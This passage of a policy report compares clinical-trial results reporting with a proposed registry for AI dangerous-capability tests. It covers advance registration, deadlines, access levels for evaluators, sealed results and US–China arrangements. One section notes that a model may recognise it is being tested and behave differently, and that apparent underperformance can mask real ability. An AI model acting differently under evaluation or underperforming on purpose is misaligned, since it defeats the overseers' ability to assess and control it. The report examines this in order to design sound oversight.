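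| EU, old register, May 2021 | 13,709 | Not measured | About 70% |
| EU, new registry, 2026 study | 234 | 49.6% | 58.1%, counting only full reports |

### Companies report more often than universities

Drug companies report trial results far more often than universities and hospitals do. On the European register in 2018, commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of the trials whose results were due, and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. In the United States, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time, after adjusting for differences such as the trial's phase and the sponsor's size. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

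The sponsor's size matters at least as much. In Europe, the quarter of trials whose sponsors ran the most trials had a reporting rate of 77.9%, compared with 18.4% for the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest. The American data show a similar gap. A large company has staff whose job is to file registry entries, while a hospital doctor who runs one trial in a career may not know that results must be reported.

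These are correlations, although they are strong and appear in both places. Large companies differ from small hospitals in money, legal advice and the kinds of trial they run, and a statistical model can adjust only for what the registry records. Companies also need regulators to approve their products, which gives them another reason to comply.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said in 2026 that companies are "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) gives a milder explanation, that many sponsors don't make time for a lengthy reporting process without enforcement. The poor reporting record of universities and government agencies supports this explanation, since they usually have less to gain than companies from hiding a failed drug.

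But neglect probably does not explain everything. DeVito and colleagues found that companies tend to report close to the deadline, and that overdue company trials are more likely than overdue university trials to stay unreported. Some companies may be deliberately withholding bad results, but the difference could also arise because companies ran out of money or closed. None of the compliance studies could compare the missing results with the posted ones.

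### What made sponsors report?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on reminder emails. Annabel Maruani and colleagues in France took 379 American trials with overdue results and randomly chose 190 whose sponsors would receive emails about their legal duty to report. They reported in the BMJ in 2014 that, after six months, 24% of the trials in the reminder group had results, compared with 14% of the rest. Because the trials were chosen at random, the emails very likely caused the difference. The gain was useful and cost almost nothing, but about three quarters of the trials in the reminder group still had no results.

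The FDA tried something similar on a larger scale on 30 March 2026, when it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, the campaign group that Bruckner founded, says this was probably the first time the FDA had contacted most of them about their reporting duty. The FDA did not hold back a comparison group, so the messages' effect will be harder to measure.

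By 2022, six national regulators in Europe were prompting sponsors to make trial results public, and TranspariMED called the outcome "remarkably successful" (RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*). Maruani's experiment makes that believable, but the regulators that chose to send prompts may be in countries where sponsors were already more willing to comply.

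The effect of public league tables is harder to assess. The Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs two websites that list sponsors with overdue results, one for American trials and one, the EU Trials Tracker, for European trials. The American site also calculates the largest fine each sponsor could face. Both sites opened in 2018. Reporting in Europe rose afterwards, but the on-time rate for American trials stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019. Embarrassment alone therefore seems to have had little effect in its first year or so. It may have more effect when someone with power over the sponsor reads the table.

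After an inquiry in 2018, a committee of the House of Commons wrote to British universities about their missing results and warned that it could summon those that did not improve. By May 2021 the most active British universities and hospitals had reported results on the European register for 94% of the trials whose results were due. Their counterparts in Belgium had reported 69% and those in Germany 58%, while those in Spain, France and the Netherlands had the lowest rates.

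Parliamentary pressure is a plausible but unproven cause of the British lead, because the universities also faced demands from research funders, regulators and campaigners at about the same time. The improvement may also be limited to the trials under scrutiny. The Health Research Authority, which oversees medical research in the UK, has since found that sponsors of two thirds of studies completed in 2023 had neither published results nor told it that they had (HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published*). This measure differs from the European one, so the finding does not prove that reporting has worsened.

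Funders can refuse the next grant to researchers who don't report their trials. TranspariMED reports that a French ministry has started to cut funding for researchers who fail to register and report their trials. It is too early to know the effect. The American experience suggests that this power does nothing unless funders use it, because industry-funded trials followed the law more often than NIH-funded ones, even though NIH runs the registry.

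European fines are also untested. According to RAPS, most national maximums are between €25,000 and €50,000, though Belgium's is €250,000. An American sponsor could in theory owe as much as the lower maximums within a week. When Bruckner described his study in May 2026, he was still asking when the first national regulator would fine anyone.

### Selective reporting inside a posted result

A sponsor can meet the deadline and still mislead readers. Most trials measure several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital, and the sponsor is supposed to name the main one in advance. If the drug has no effect on the main outcome but seems to help with a lesser one, the sponsor may present the lesser one as if it had been the main outcome from the start. Researchers call this outcome switching.

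Switching outcomes matters because one of them will often look good by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that the drug will appear to work on at least one.

Registration lets outsiders check whether the outcomes reported in a published article match those originally registered. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared them for 147 properly registered trials in 2009 and found differences in 31%. They could determine the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

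Journals, even those that helped create the registration rule, have been slow to police the problem. In a later project called COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks. They found that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the editor, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. Researchers also added, on average, about five outcomes per article that they had not specified in advance, without disclosing the additions.

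Results on ClinicalTrials.gov are usually more complete than those in journals, especially on side effects, according to the Bennett Institute. One reason is that the American registry requires sponsors to fill in a table with fixed fields, and staff review each entry before accepting it. The new European registry accepts uploaded documents instead, which probably explains how 47 sponsors could file a report without the essential figures. The EMA plans to require structured numerical results but has not set a date.

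Sponsors can still manipulate the numbers they enter in a table with set fields. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* looked for signs of this in results posted on the American registry. If sponsors had altered disappointing results to make them look significant, unusually many would fall just past the threshold for statistical significance. The study found little sign of this among large companies. Their late-stage trials succeeded more often than their earlier ones, mostly because the companies had dropped the drugs that did badly. In late-stage trials by small companies, the number of results jumped at the threshold, and dropping weak drugs could not fully explain the trials' success.

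Registration may also have made published trials less likely to report benefits from new treatments. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by one branch of NIH. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. The timing fits this explanation, but the comparison covers only 55 trials and has no control group, and heart treatment had improved so much by 2000 that it was harder for a new drug to show any extra benefit. *How does ClinicalTrials.gov Impact Company Innovation?* (2024) therefore overstates the case when it cites their work as evidence that the registry's appearance led to more negative results.

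### China, and trials in several countries

China has two main registries. A hospital in Chengdu has run the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry since 2005. The World Health Organization recognises it, so an entry there satisfies the journals' rule. The national drug regulator has a separate public platform for trials that companies run to get a medicine approved. Under rules in force since July 2020, companies must register those trials before they begin and add the results after they end.

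Much less is known about whether Chinese sponsors comply, and their on-time rate could be better or worse than the Western ones. Independent researchers can measure compliance in the United States and Europe because they have funding for audits and can download registry records in bulk. China appears to have no public tracker that names each sponsor with an overdue trial.

Drug trial sponsors in China responded strongly when approvals were at stake. In July 2015, the country's drug regulator told companies with 1,622 pending applications to check their trial data before inspectors did, and threatened severe penalties for fraud. Companies withdrew most of the applications. Some data may have been incomplete rather than fraudulent, but so many withdrawals in so short a time are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The campaign improved the data the regulator received, but that is different from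 making results public.

Trials that run in several countries add problems that no single regulator can fix. More than a third of the trials on the old European register had sites in more than one country, and each country kept its own entry. In 1,890 trials, these entries gave different end dates, typically about seven weeks apart. Some countries listed another 5,754 trials as finished while others listed them as still running. Most of those had an end date that should be recorded only once the trial is over in every country, so many had probably finished and had results due that nobody was counting.

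The new registry gives each trial a single record, but national regulators still handle enforcement. In 2026 one of them told TranspariMED that it could not identify the overdue trials it was responsible for, a problem the EMA has since fixed. According to TranspariMED, none of the major countries had a perfect reporting record among the first 234 trials.

American law covers some trials abroad, but compliance varies. Trials with sites both in the United States and elsewhere had nearly twice the odds of reporting on time as purely American ones, perhaps because large companies run many of them, although DeVito and colleagues tried to adjust for that. Trials entirely outside the United States but still covered by its law had less than half the odds of ever reporting. The sponsor of a trial in China of a Chinese drug with no American connection has no obligation to the FDA, even if it voluntarily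 registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov.

The journals' rule applies across borders more easily than any of these laws, because a researcher in Shanghai and one in Boston may want to publish in the same journal. WHO helps by combining the national registries in one search portal and offering each trial a single number to use everywhere. But the portal contains only what sponsors have entered, and the journals' rule covers only registration. A sponsor that must report results in three countries still has to meet separate deadlines and fill in separate forms for each country's regulator, which may not follow up.

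## How a disclosure duty could be written and checked across borders

Governments could require AI developers to register dangerous capability tests in advance and post the results by release day, much as sponsors do for clinical trials. They would have to adapt the medical rules, because a model can change after its tests, it may detect that it is being tested, and the results may be too dangerous to publish in full. Other countries could check results for open-weight models by repeating the tests, but they would need the developer's help with closed ones. China and the United States resumed official talks on AI in 2026 but have not announced any agreement to share test results.

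### Comparing AI releases with clinical trials

Of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted, 1.1% had a published safety result by launch and 3.6% had one at any time. The closest figures for American clinical trials in 2019 were 40.9% published on time and 63.8% published at any time. But the trial sponsors were legally required to publish and the Chinese developers were not, so the gap does not measure how well either group obeys the law.

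Journal publication is a better comparison, since no law requires it. In the 2014 review that Goldacre and colleagues cited, about 46% of registered trials had appeared in a journal, still almost 13 times the Chinese rate. But researchers build careers on journal articles, while an AI company gains little from publishing a failed safety test, so a law might not be enough to bring AI developers up to medical reporting rates.

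### List the models, not the tests

Ethics committees and drug regulators approve most drug trials before they start, so somebody other than the sponsor has a record of them. Nobody outside an AI company has a full list of its tests, and a company may run hundreds while training a model. A law requiring a company to list them all would therefore depend on the company's honesty.

Models are easier to count, so a government could list every model family that passes a computing threshold or that a company offers to the public, and require a few tests for each. For each test, the developer would have to enter either a result or "not run". In the earlier example of 60 developers, this would separate the silent companies that had never tested from the 8 that were hiding bad results, which could keep hiding them only by lying or missing a visible deadline.

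Parts of such a list already exist in China. The internet regulator lists approved chatbots, and the commerce ministry has registered some exports of AI technology since October 2026. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The trade publication Compliance Week argues that adding dangerous capabilities to China's chatbot filings would require new standards but no new legal theory.

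Models that a company uses only internally would be the hardest to list, because outsiders never see a release. A computing threshold would cover them in principle, but enforcing it would require developers or their cloud providers to report large training runs.

### Registering a test before running it

An AI developer could register a test before it knows the result, as the sponsor of a clinical trial does, and record the number of attempts and the scores that would count as dangerous or reassuring. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers already get full marks only if they state these scores and say whether they chose them before or after the test. In one of its examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and calls for more testing.

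Without advance registration of thresholds, a developer whose model scored 64% could set the danger threshold at 65% after seeing the result, much like outcome switching in medical trials.

Developers also test unfinished models constantly, and registering every quick check would waste time. The duty could cover tests on the version a company intends to release, plus any earlier result that crosses a registered threshold. A duty limited to final tests would miss problems like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

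Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Registration does not solve this and could make it worse if the exact tasks became public and ended up in training data. The public entry should therefore describe the test, while an evaluator keeps the tasks private. The entry could also state how often the model mentioned being tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that reading a model's written reasoning helps evaluators distinguish a real limit from a refusal or apparent underperformance. Reading it will help less if other models' reasoning becomes as unrevealing as Astra's.

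### Deadlines for models that keep changing

American sponsors have 12 months to report the results of a clinical trial, which would be far too long for AI. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 less than three months after GLM-5.2. Release day is a sensible deadline for a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw it. Results for an open-weight model should be published some days before release, because nobody can recall copies once they have been downloaded.

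The deadline must also leave enough time for proper tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But over 20 business days, the model may change so much that the version evaluators test differs materially from the one customers get.

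As one remedy, the developer could rerun a small set of tests on the final version and repeat the full test if any score moved by more than a margin registered in advance. For a model that is never released, the deadline could run from the end of testing or, if the developer left that date blank, from the date it had originally planned.

### A form with fixed questions

European sponsors could meet their registry's requirements with nearly empty documents, so an AI registry needs a form with specific fields. STREAM would be a good starting point. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, a human or other comparison, and how the results were interpreted. Some criteria are alternatives, so a test with a human baseline that is graded by another model would use 23 of the 28.

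A developer earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating which capability a test measures and which threat it concerns. For a full point, the developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and state any major limitations. Information counts only if it appears in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for referring readers to other documents.

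STREAM also lists items that companies seldom report voluntarily, such as notable disagreements about what the results mean, predictions of near-term performance, and evidence that would prove the conclusions wrong. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, to check that the wording was clear. That is a fairly small trial for a form that a law might require a whole industry to use.

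STREAM grades only the reporting, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. The first version is designed for question-based tests, so tests on practice networks and trials with human novices would need their own forms.

STREAM lets developers leave out hazardous details without losing marks if an independent party vouches for those details. In one sample biology question, the pathogen and laboratory steps are blacked out, but readers can still see roughly how long the missing passages are and how difficult the question is.

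### Tracking and penalties

Software could compare the list of released models with the registry each day and name any developer whose results were overdue. It could also send reminders, which had a measurable effect on clinical trial sponsors. Someone would still have to read a sample of the entries, because software can check that a field is filled in but not whether the entry makes sense. China has no public tracker of overdue drug trials, so a tracker for Chinese AI models might have to start abroad.

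The FDA's unused fines suggest that a small automatic penalty could work better than a huge one left to an official's discretion. For example, a model might lose its registry number if its test report is overdue, and government buyers and cloud marketplaces could refuse any model without a valid number. Medical journals used a similar rule to get trials registered. The penalty should apply to late or false reports but never to bad scores, because penalizing bad scores would give developers another reason to avoid running the tests.

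### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator's approval means little if the evaluator had almost no access to the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and a registry could print the level that applied beside each result.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | The minimum, such as yes-or-no statements about its own tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
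| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and retrain the model on chosen data | Its test methods and sample sizes | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect the model's inner workings fully and test its filters separately | Full test reports and transcripts | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the EU Code's three standards of "appropriate" access, which the Code does not spell out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its inner workings, as at AL3, but lacks the developer's test records and details of the model's training data.

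An evaluator with deeper access could leak ways around the safeguards, or use the model's internal signals to work out parts of its design. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do and giving them accounts that expire.

### A registry entry for an invented model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou called Lanting plans to release the weights of a model, Lanting-3, on 15 May. On 1 March it opens a registry entry listing three tests. The first gives the model 20 attempts at the 20-step network attack from the start of this account. The second is a 150-question biology test, and the third measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests before and after cheap retraining.

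Lanting also registers its thresholds. Three successful network attacks in 20 attempts would show a dangerous capability. No successes would be reassuring, though a model with a true success rate of 10% would have about a 12% chance of failing all 20. A biology score below 50% would rule out expert-level help.

An outside evaluator begins work on 1 April with AL3 access for 20 business days. The model breaks into the network in 2 of 20 attempts, just below the threshold. Lanting then trains it further. Its quick cyber score rises by more than the registered margin, so the evaluator repeats the test, and the new version succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts. Both results stay in the entry, and the report comes out on 5 May, ten days before the planned release.

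| Subject | Public summary | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 5 of 20 attempts (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49%), so the model reached the threshold | Transcripts and any unknown software flaws |
| Biology | 58%, so the test could not rule out expert-level help | Questions and answers |
| Safeguards | 93% of dangerous requests refused, falling to 6% after retraining | The retraining method and data |
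| Outside evaluation | The evaluator's name, access level, time, funding and disagreements with Lanting | The evaluator's full report |
| Missing details | What kind of material Lanting withheld and who has seen it | The withheld material |

The evaluator and Lanting's home regulator would receive the annex. Regulators in other markets could ask for it, but China's 2021 vulnerability rules might stop Lanting from sending them the unknown flaws.

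Under the registry, Lanting could still go ahead with the release, offer the model only online, or cancel it, but it would have to report the results in every case. The public summary might help criminals decide which model to download, but software companies and hospitals would get ten days' warning, and governments could try to persuade Lanting to wait.

### Repeating tests on open weights

Once the weights were public, a foreign government could check Lanting's claims by running the same network attack in its own laboratory, as CAISI did with other tests on GLM-5.2.

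Two honest laboratories will often get different scores. If the foreign laboratory recorded 8 successes in 20 attempts, compared with Lanting's 5, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If Lanting had reported 1 success and the laboratory had found 12, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tests. Even then, the laboratory might have used better tools or let the model generate more text, so the registry entry needs to record the tools used and how much text the model could generate.

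Chinese developers have reasons to keep publishing the model weights that such checks require. Tech Policy Press suggests that open models earn China goodwill abroad, and that they may also bring business to its cloud companies and challenge expensive American products.

### Checking a closed model

For a closed model, the evaluator has to visit the developer or connect to its servers. Either way, the developer could give the evaluator a safer model than the one customers use.

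One tool that could help is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which software is running. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that could show that a particular model got a particular score without revealing its weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at once.

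Until then, an evaluator from a third country may be the most practical choice. It could test American and Chinese models on the same terms, as long as both governments trusted its staff and security.

### Sealed records

Developers could also keep results private while letting others detect later changes to them. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can recover the file from the string. An evaluator could publish the string on the day a test ended and keep the results confidential. If a regulator obtained the file two years later, it could compute the string again and compare it with the published one to see whether anyone had altered a score.

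If the file contained only "pass" or "fail", an outsider could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this. Lanting could also publish the fingerprint of the model it tested, so that anyone who downloaded the weights could confirm they came from that model.

A fingerprint cannot show that the original result was honest. Suppose the true success rate of Lanting's model is 25%. In a test of 20 attempts, the model has about a 9% chance of succeeding fewer than three times, which would put it below the threshold. If Lanting secretly ran the test five times, it would have about a 38% chance of getting at least one such result, which it could then seal. Registering each run in advance, with an outsider present, would make this much harder.

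### Recognising each other's evaluators

Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country would accept test results from a laboratory in another. The idea appears in China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance, and AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen also mentioned it in remarks to TC260's working group. Developers would not have to repeat the same test for every government.

Chemical safety offers a precedent for sharing test results across borders. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety data if the laboratories followed common test methods and good laboratory practice. The comparison with AI is limited, because a chemical stays the same from one laboratory to the next and most of these governments were already on friendly terms.

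China and the United States could begin by recognising each other's evaluators as competent without accepting any of their results. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could each test the same older open-weight model, seal their scores and reveal them at the same time. Close agreement would show that both can run the test properly, but not that either would report honestly on an important new model from its own country.

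Countries would also find it difficult to agree on who should host a shared registry. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The United States seems unlikely to give such a body authority over its developers, since it called even a UN scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach". National registries that use the same form and give each model one shared number would be more realistic, much like the WHO's arrangement for clinical trials.

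### Market access as leverage

A government can make reporting a condition of selling in its market, wherever the developer is based. This works best on companies that want foreign customers, as Chinese developers increasingly do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* argues against shutting Chinese models out of the American market. A reporting requirement would be one alternative to a ban that keeps the incentive to publish.

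Each country should apply the same rule to its own companies. If the United States required registry entries from DeepSeek but not from xAI, China could fairly call it protectionism.

Restricting market access gives less leverage over open-weight models, because anyone can download them without dealing with the developer. Restrictions would still affect cloud providers that host the models and large customers that use them.

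### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November. Companies already have to register before transferring the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there, and must keep doing so until the final list takes effect. The registration form covers the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its expected value. The ministry's summary of the form does not mention safety tests.

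The proposals would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to the ministry's answers to reporters on the Chinese news site ifeng. A public test score is unlikely to count as technology, but an evaluator's attack tools or transcripts showing exactly how a model built a working attack might.

Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source releases would generally qualify for automatic licences. A Chinese laboratory could therefore publish a test method more easily, in legal terms, than share it privately with CAISI. Automatic licences probably would not cover anything on the banned list.

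The controls may allow foreign evaluators to test a restricted model on servers in China. The ministry says that foreign use of such a model through an API, app or website is not a technology export, according to Yicai. Installing the model on servers abroad generally is one, though a company can get an automatic licence to deploy it on its own overseas cloud. The ministry did not address access to a model's inner workings.

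### American restrictions and trade secrets

American rules can also block outside testing. The June export controls on Anthropic's models blocked access by foreigners, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). They therefore appear to have excluded evaluators from friendly countries as well as from China. The government could impose similar controls again.

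Developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Just Security considers the charge technically weak, but the dispute helps explain why a company might refuse to send thousands of test transcripts to a foreign government.

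Chinese officials have similar concerns. In July they discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak proprietary AI technology, according to RANE. If that became law, an engineer who told a foreign evaluator too much could be prosecuted, even if they meant well.

### The state of US–China talks

The first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Graylin and colleagues found in 2026 that export controls and blacklists of Chinese companies remain the main grievance in China's AI industry. Beijing may therefore ask for chips in return for any promise about safety tests.

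During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). They had held the first session by 24 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Days later they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither side agreed to slow development (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026).

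Work on the incident channel continued in October even as China announced its export controls, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). On 19 November the two presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

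Experts disagree about how much AI talks between the United States and China can achieve. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on export controls. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, supports talks on practical risk management but warns that trust is low and that unrelated disputes have derailed earlier efforts. More pressure might win concessions, but it would make Chinese developers less willing to give American evaluators access to their models.

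The two governments could use the incident channel for a limited form of disclosure without waiting for a treaty. Each could promise to warn the other when a domestic developer was about to release the weights of a model that had crossed a cyber threshold. In Lanting's case, the message would need to include only the model's name, the threshold and the release date. The American government could check the claim as soon as the weights were released.
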